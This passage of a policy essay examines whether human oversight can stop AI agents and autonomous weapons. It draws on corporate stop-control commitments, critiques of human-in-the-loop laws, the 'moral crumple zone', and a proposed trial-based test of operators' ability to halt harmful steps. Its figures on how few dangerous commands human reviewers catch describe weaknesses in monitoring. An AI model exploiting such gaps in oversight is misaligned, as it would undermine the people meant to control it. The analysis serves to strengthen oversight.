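Voluntary commitments could fill part of the gap in the last row. In a September 2026 accord with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards would help companies stop agents if they required, for example, a current list of every running agent and regular tests of the stop control, neither of which OpenAI had in adequate form in July. Requiring only a written procedure would change little.

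### What the rules assume about people

Most of these rules depend on a person who understands the system, notices when it goes wrong and acts in time. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such a person and argued that the evidence shows people can't do what the policies expect. Green is more worried that requiring human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and then nobody asks whether the agency should use it.

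Those policies concerned government decisions such as bail and benefits, but the argument also applies to attacks. An army reluctant to field a weapon with a 10% error rate might accept it if a person had to approve each strike. If that person caught one error in seven, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, about 8.6% of strikes would still be mistakes. The approval requirement would have made the weapon politically acceptable without making it much safer.

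Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticize lawmakers for assuming that adding a person to a system combines the strengths of both. It can instead combine their weaknesses, because a machine can leave a person too little time or information to use their own strengths. They also object that laws rarely specify the person's role, which may be to correct errors, give reasons for a decision, slow it down or take responsibility for it. An operator who is there to catch errors needs time and independent information, while one who is there to take responsibility needs the power to refuse.

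Someone who has the responsibility without that power is in what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. For example, in 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian while it was driving itself and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber, although federal investigators found that the company's poor supervision of its drivers had contributed to the crash.

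The combat cases fit Elish's idea less well. Investigators cleared the crews of the Patriot battery and the Vincennes, and no senior official took the blame instead. Armed forces may treat their own staff more leniently than prosecutors treat a driver. For the victims' families, though, holding nobody responsible is hardly better than blaming the wrong person.

### Why keep a person responsible

Defenders of oversight rules reply that a person must be accountable for an attack because a machine can't be. In 2019 the members of the UN weapons convention agreed on the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Pentagon's law of war manual likewise assigns legal duties to people and does not require weapons to make legal judgements. On this view, an operator who catches few errors still matters, because a commander who knows that a court may later examine the attack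 will be more careful about which weapons to release.

That reply is a stronger reason to hold commanders responsible than to put a junior operator in front of a screen. The duty to cancel an attack comes closer to requiring an operator, since it applies after the attack has begun. But it applies only once a mistake becomes apparent. If nobody is watching, or the screen doesn't show the relevant fact, the mistake never becomes apparent and nobody breaks the rule. A state could therefore reduce its legal risk by looking less closely, unless the law also obliges it to keep watch. The protocol does require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but lawyers disagree about how much monitoring this requires for a weapon that flies beyond radio range.

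Most critics of oversight rules still want to keep a person involved. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works before the public reviews the plan. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the person's role and then regulate the human and the machine together.

Such proof for an offensive agent could start from tests like those armies already run on weapons. The directive requires realistic testing of hardware and software against an enemy who fights back. Testers could include the operator in these trials, stage a harmful step at an unannounced moment, and count a success only if the agent reaches a safe state before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose a rule demanded 95% confidence that operators stop at least 90% of such steps. They would have to succeed in all of 29 trials, because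 a team whose true rate was exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they failed once, they would need 45 successes in 46 trials.

A few dozen trials are feasible for a weapon or a commercial agent. Testers would have to include night shifts and several operators, and repeat the trials after each major update, which could mean every few months for the newest models. Secret cyber operations would need an inspector with the right clearance.

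A requirement like this would also change who is blamed for accidents. If an army or company had to show beforehand that its operators could stop the agent in time, an accident they had no chance to prevent would count against the organisation, because it had claimed they could. An operator would still be responsible for harm she could have prevented, for example by heeding a clear warning that she read and ignored.
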